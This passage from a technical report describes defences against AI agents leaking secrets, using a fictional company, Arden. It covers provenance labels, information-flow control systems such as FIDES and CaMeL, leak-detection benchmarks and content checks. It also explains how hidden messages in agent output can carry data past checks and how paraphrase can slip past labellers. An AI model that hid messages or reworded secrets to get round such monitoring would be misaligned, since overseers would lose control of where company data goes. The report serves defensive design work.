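Kalai and colleagues propose a limit that still allows free text. Their method draws a text from one of several models at random and compares the probabilities that all the models assign to it. It usually releases the text if the probabilities are similar. If some models assign the text a far lower probability than others do, it usually rejects the text and tries again, up to R times, after which it sends nothing. If enough of the models are safe, a hidden message in the response can leak at most log₂(R +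 1) bits, or 3 bits when R is 7.

Arden could use models that haven't been given the memo as the safe models. A text that the memo makes much more likely would then rarely get through. But even safe models can assign very different probabilities to the same long text, so the method might often send nothing. The limit also applies to each response separately, so a long correspondence can leak more. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on artificial distributions and images, and its usefulness for email is still unknown.

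These restrictions are justified when an agent handles a valuable secret and writes to people who may be trying to extract it. They would be excessive for many of the leaks in ordinary work. When an agent copies an internal reminder into a meeting recap, the sentence isn't in code, so a content check can interpret it as easily as the recipient can. Glukhov and colleagues themselves accept that filters make attacks harder. A content check could catch the reminder and let the rest of the recap go out, whereas an agent limited to eight fixed replies couldn't write a recap at all.

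## Tracking where the information came from, and what content checks add to it

Two of Arden's agents can email the same sentence about Halden, one after reading the board memo and the other after reading a newspaper. To tell the emails apart, Arden needs a record of what each agent read. Provenance tracking keeps that record by attaching a label to each piece of data and passing the label on to anything the agent produces from that data. Security researchers call this information-flow control and have applied it to ordinary programs since the 1970s.

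### Labels from source to recipient

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. One kind of label it supports is the set of people who may read a piece of data. Such labels work in three steps:

1. When a tool reads a source, the software attaches the source's label to the result. For an email, the permitted readers might be its sender and recipients.
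2. When the model writes something, the software combines the labels of everything in the model's context. Only people who may read all of it may read the output.
3. At the send point, ordinary code compares the output's permitted readers with the recipients.

If the sources have reader sets S₁ to Sₙ and the message goes to a set of recipients R, the message may leave only if

R ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

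Suppose the directors and Tom may read the Halden memo, and Tom and Priya may read Priya's quote for the staff day. Then only Tom may receive an email that draws on both. Under these rules, the following would happen if the agents tried to send the Arden texts to outsiders.

| Text | What the agent read | Who may receive the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, copied sentence | Memo | Directors, Tom | Blocked |
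| B, paraphrase | Memo | Directors, Tom | Blocked |
| C, summary in an email | Memo and Priya's quote | Tom | Blocked, lunch order included |
| D, advice | Memo and public price list | Directors, Tom | Blocked |
| D, advice | Public price list only | Anyone | Released |
| E, press report | Newspaper | Anyone | Released |

The code doesn't check the wording, so it treats the paraphrase the same as the copy. It also gives the two versions of text D different verdicts, which someone reading only the text can't do. But it would block Tom's email to Priya even if the model had left out the sentence about Halden, because the model had still read the memo.

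### Why rewriting does not remove a label

Wu and Gong state this property as a theorem. Let τ(d) be the restrictions that apply to some data d, let φ be any rewriting by a language model, and let π be the rule that passes labels on. Then

π(τ(d)) ⊇ τ(φ(d))

The labels passed on therefore include every restriction that should apply to the rewritten text, and possibly some that shouldn't. A label records which sources a text derives from, and rewriting the text doesn't change its sources. When the model combines several texts, the rule keeps the restrictions of all of them. For example, "Improved login security" still carries the Project Titan label, although a search for "Titan" finds nothing.

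The theorem is true almost by definition, since a rule that keeps every label can't lose one. Its assumptions are the hard part to meet. Someone must have recorded every restriction, and every message between agents must pass through the software that carries the labels. Wu and Gong also assume that no attacker controls an agent.

Most importantly, the data must have the right label to begin with. Wu and Gong's system labels data partly by having a language model read what an agent wrote and match it to a list of the company's data types. In a test, GPT-5 mini identified both the data and its destination in all 5 cases that used exact names, but in only 5 of 8 paraphrases and 5 of 7 vague references. It took "comp data" to mean salaries when the phrase meant salary bands.

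A paraphrase can therefore get past a system that assigns labels by reading the text. Arden can avoid this by attaching the memo's label when a tool opens the file, before any model has rewritten the contents.

### No sending after reading a secret

In the coarsest form of tracking, once an agent has opened a secret file, it can't send anything outside the company until the software clears its context. This requires only a list of tool calls. It stops paraphrases, hints and private codes because no message leaves the company.

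Costa and colleagues point out that enforcing full noninterference, as Goguen and Meseguer define it, would amount to roughly this rule, which they consider too restrictive. Under it, an agent that summarized the memo in the morning couldn't confirm lunch for forty in the afternoon.

FIDES instead aims for "explicit secrecy", which covers secret content that flows into a message but not what someone can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose Tom tells an agent to cancel the staff day if the memo gives a date in March. The cancellation can be a fixed sentence that contains nothing from the memo, but sending it still reveals something about the memo.

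*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agent programs, warns that such choices can leak information efficiently if a system tracks only data. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that also labels decisions. It checks an agent's plan before running it, and every step inside an "if" branch inherits the condition's label. The cancellation would inherit the memo's label, so the system would reject it.

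Arden can make the coarse rule more practical by starting a fresh agent for each task, so the agent that books rooms never opens the memo. This works only if the agents don't share notes or memory, and it doesn't help when one task, such as writing a meeting recap for a supplier, needs both secret and harmless material.

### How FIDES and CaMeL stop labels from spreading

FIDES keeps restricted or untrusted text away from the model that plans the work, and so does CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. Both build on the "Dual LLM" pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison described in 2023. A planning model calls the tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the text. The software stores the text in variables, and the planning model sees only the variable names.

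Suppose Tom asks an agent to summarize the memo for the directors and then confirm lunch with Priya:

1. The planner calls a tool to read the memo. The software stores the text in a variable that carries the memo's label.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model for a summary. The software puts the summary in a second variable with the same label.
3. The planner sends the second variable to the directors, which the label permits.
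4. The planner writes to Priya. It has never seen the memo, so its email doesn't carry the memo's label and can leave.

If the planner tried to send Priya the summary, the code at the send point would stop it.

CaMeL and FIDES differ in how much the planner may learn from tool results. A CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). FIDES hides a result in a variable only if the result would add restrictions to the planner's context. The planner may open the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label.

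FIDES can also limit the quarantined model to a short answer, such as yes or no. A company may allow a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text, because the answer carries only one bit. But one bit can still reveal a secret, such as whether the memo mentions Halden.

Costa and colleagues measured how much tracking hinders agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed when not under attack.

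| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Simple agent, label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Using variables restored some of the performance lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Current models would probably do better.

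These results come from research on hijacked agents and don't apply directly to secrets. In the experiment, FIDES created variables for untrusted data but not for confidential data. Kolluri and colleagues' policy also has an exception that Arden shouldn't copy. If the decision to send a message came from a trusted context, the policy assumes the user meant to share the contents and allows the message even when the recipient isn't permitted to read them. In ordinary leaks, such as the recap that includes an internal reminder, the user asked for the message but didn't know what would be in it, so Arden should compare labels with recipients every time.

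### Provenance across departments: PhantomEcosystem

Labels also have to stay attached when one agent passes text to another. In Wu and Gong's system, each agent has a companion program that tags the agent's messages with a signed token that points back to the source. Before the marketing agent emails a customer, its companion program queries the research department's program to check whether outsiders may receive material from that source. The reply is only yes or no, so the marketing agent doesn't receive the reason Titan is off limits.

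Wu and Gong tested the system on PhantomEcosystem, the benchmark of 160 violations and 40 legitimate cases. Its invented workflows involve 17 kinds of agents.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based DLP | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Provenance tokens | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Blocking everything | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Blocking everything gets about the same F1 as the tokens, so recall by type of leak is more informative. In 20 cases, someone could infer restricted information from metadata or behavior. The tokens caught 19 of these, while the DLP rules and the judge caught none.

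But the precision of 0.93 implies that the token system flagged about 11 of the 40 harmless workflows, or 28 percent. The other two methods flagged none. At that rate, a company that sends 10,000 messages a week, 50 of them leaks, would get more than 2,700 false alarms along with 48 real ones.

The comparison also favors the tokens because the judge received only one action at a time and had no information about other departments' rules. Part of the gap therefore reflects missing information. Sample code in the paper's appendix also includes special rules for side channels and for risky combinations of data, so the tokens may not account for all of the high recall. They clearly matter, though, since removing them reduced the F1 to 0.53.

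A separate program that had correct labels for all the data agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 98.5 percent of cases, so deciding what to block was easy once the labels were right.

### Reconstructing provenance from logs: NeuroTaint

A company that can't build labels into its agents may still have logs of what they read and sent. NeuroTaint, the tracking system in *Ghost in the Agent*, uses such logs to reconstruct where the information came from. It runs after the agent has finished, so it can find a leak but not prevent one.

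For each sending call, NeuroTaint looks for evidence that an earlier source contributed to it, starting with the cheapest test:

1. It searches the message for a canary token that it added to the source.
2. It measures the longest common subsequence as a share of the shorter text, and reports a match at 15 percent.
3. It compares the embeddings of the source and the message.
4. It splits the source into chunks and compares each one with the message.
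5. If nothing matches, it replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call.

NeuroTaint also saves its records alongside anything the agent stores in memory, so it can connect a message to a file the agent read days earlier.

The paper tests NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, a source influences what the agent sends or does.

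| Evidence needed to find the connection | Scenarios | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Canary token | 15 | 15 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 |
| Shared meaning | 85 | 75 |
| One part of a long source | 15 | 15 |
| Effect on the agent's decision | 40 | 37 |

Seven of the 13 misses involved several rounds of paraphrasing, which weakened the resemblance until it fell below the threshold. A label attached at the source would have survived those rounds, but NeuroTaint has to infer most connections from resemblance, so like content checks, it can miss information that has been paraphrased repeatedly.

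NeuroTaint also produced 16 false alarms in the 200 scenarios without a connection, a rate of 8 percent. It flagged all 14 scenarios in which the message merely shared a topic with the source, and one of the six in which the model could have known the content from training. Most of a company's email shares topics with its secrets, so the rate in practice could be far above 8 percent.

Even the low false-alarm rate on the other harmless scenarios is uncertain. The paper gives a similarity threshold of 0.60 for ordinary comparisons and 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If the harmless scenarios used the 0.95 threshold, the test setup itself made false alarms on them less likely.

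The paper compares NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES that flagged 106 of the 200 harmless scenarios and missed 92 of the 200 real connections. The false alarms are plausible, because a system that labels everything an agent writes after reading a source will flag a lot of harmless text. But such a system should miss very little, so the misses are harder to explain.

This version of FIDES flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the 92 misses. It may not have recognized those frameworks' tools. It also missed 25 of 30 connections that crossed sessions or agents, where its labels had disappeared. The comparison is good evidence that tracking fails when labels are missing, but weak evidence about how well FIDES works as Costa and colleagues designed it.

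TaintBench also defines a source as a tool that may return an attacker's text, so it tests whether outside material influenced an action, not whether a secret reached the wrong person. To use NeuroTaint to detect leaks, Arden would have to list its confidential files as sources and also check who received each message.

### What tracking costs

The main drawback is over-labeling. *Information Flow Control* (2026), a project page from Columbia University's DAPLab, calls the problem "taint explosion," in which restrictions spread to everything because any word a model reads can affect any word it writes. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) examined 353 pairs, each consisting of an input to a language model and a sensitive operation later in the same program. Information flowed from the input to the operation in only 110 of them. A tracker that assumed it always did would over-label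 the other 69 percent.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) nevertheless concludes that combining all the input labels is the only safe assumption for now. Labeling smaller units can help. For example, Arden could label each paragraph of its meeting notes separately and give the agent only the paragraphs that the supplier may read. But once a model reads the whole file, its output carries every paragraph's restrictions.

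Some data has no label. Giving it the strictest label by default is safest, but then a single unlabeled file can stop an agent from writing to anyone outside. A permissive default can let secrets through. FIDES normally treats the user's own instructions as public, so if Tom types "We're buying Halden, so ask Priya for the larger room", tracking won't stop the agent from telling Priya about the purchase.

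Labels can also get lost when an agent saves its notes in a file that has no place for a label, or when a colleague pastes a summary into a new document. *SPA* stores labels with saved results and restores them when the agent reuses the results, but it can't do this for copies made outside the system.

Labels only accumulate, so someone has to decide when a text may leave despite its label. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting their agent ask a person to lift the restriction on a piece of data, but left this out because the right answer depends on the situation. Instead, a person must approve each message that would break the rules. Telling the planner about labels and rules in advance reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, because the planner could often find a way to do the task that needed no approval.

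Arden also has to lift the memo's restriction on 12 March. This is easier when labels point back to the source, as Wu and Gong's tokens do, because Arden can change the rule in one place. If the software copied the restriction into every derived file, someone would have to find and change each one.

### Narrowing labels by writing the text again

Content checks can reduce over-labeling by showing which sources a text actually needed. The safest way to do this comes from Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*:

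1. The model writes a text from all the documents in its context.
2. The system removes the most restricted documents and calculates the text's perplexity again. If it rises by no more than a set tolerance, those documents probably contributed little.
3. The model writes a new text from the remaining documents only.
4. The system discards the original and releases the new text, with the labels of the documents that remain.

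The last two steps make errors much less dangerous. Suppose the system wrongly decides that the memo contributed nothing to text C, because one sentence about Halden barely changes the average for a long email. The model then rewrites the email to Priya without the memo, and the Halden sentence disappears. The mistake can make the email less useful, but it can't disclose the memo. If the system had removed the label and sent the original, the same mistake would have leaked the Halden sentence.

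This also solves a problem with text E. Under ordinary tracking, an agent that has read both the memo and the newspaper can't send the press report, but it can send a version that is rewritten from the newspaper alone.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. Each of 64 questions came with 14 documents, and the method had to find every smallest set of documents that could answer the question. It found exactly the right sets for 86 percent of the questions. When the model was asked which documents it had used, its answer was completely right only 2 to 13 percent of the time, depending on the model's size, so a company shouldn't rely on an agent's own list of its sources.

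The method did less well on news articles. The smaller model relaxed the label in 57 percent of the cases where this was possible. When it relaxed a label, 23 percent of the time it had dropped an article that the answer needed. In a leak check, dropping a needed source would make the email worse but would not disclose a secret.

The guarantee holds only if the memo and any notes derived from it are gone, and the person's request doesn't contain the secret. The number of model calls can grow quickly when every document has a different label, but two levels, such as public and secret, need only a few.

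*GIF* (2026) proposes a finer measurement, which slightly changes the numbers that represent each part of the input and records how much the model's output probabilities shift. A company could ignore the labels on parts that have very little effect. But it would then send the original text, so a wrong measurement could release a secret.

### Using content checks alongside labels

Content checks also cover data that tracking misses. When Tom types the Halden news into his request, a language model given a description of what a venue needs can flag the news in the email to Priya. String checks can find a live key that someone pasted into an unlabeled file. Arden should therefore run the checks that take little compute on every message, even when the labels permit it.

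A content check can sort the messages that the labels forbid so that a person reviews the most likely leaks first. In the week with 10,000 messages and 50 leaks, suppose 600 messages, including all 50 leaks, come from agents that had read something the recipient may not see. A language model with the error rates of AgentLeak's judge would flag about 46 of the leaks and 34 harmless messages. Its precision would be 58 percent, compared with 7 percent if it checked all 10,000 messages. The real improvement would probably be smaller, since harmless messages from those agents are more likely to resemble a secret, but labels can still remove most of the harmless messages before the slow check begins.

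*Ghost in the Agent* tested a similar combination by having language models review the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms but also 8 of the 187 real connections, while GPT-4.1-mini dismissed 61 real ones. The instructions included a hint that some alarms might come from a shared topic, which made the task easier. The dismissed real connections are still a good reason to use the model's verdict to order the queue rather than to release messages automatically.

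Arden could process each outgoing message in this order:

1. Run the string checks, and block any message that contains a live key.
2. Compare the labels with the recipients. If the labels permit the message and the cheap checks find nothing, send it.
3. If the labels forbid it, have the model write it again without the restricted sources.
4. If the task can't be done without those sources, have a language model rank the message for human review.

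The right combination depends on the kind of secret:

| Kind of secret | Content check | What tracking adds | If the labels forbid the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, such as an access key | Exact match with stored hashes, then format patterns | Can keep the key in a variable that the model never reads | Block the message |
| Record, such as a customer's debts | Exact data matching, then a language model for reworded records | A separate label for each customer's data | Write the message again without the record, or hold it for review |
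| Fact, such as the Halden purchase | Embedding search, then a language model with the secret or a permitted scope | Separates a press report from a leak with the same wording | Write the message again without the memo, or hold it for review |
| Conclusion, such as the advice to wait | Language model that answers questions about the conclusion, with many misses likely | Shows whether the agent had read the memo | Write the message again without the memo. For the most valuable secrets, allow no sending after reading |
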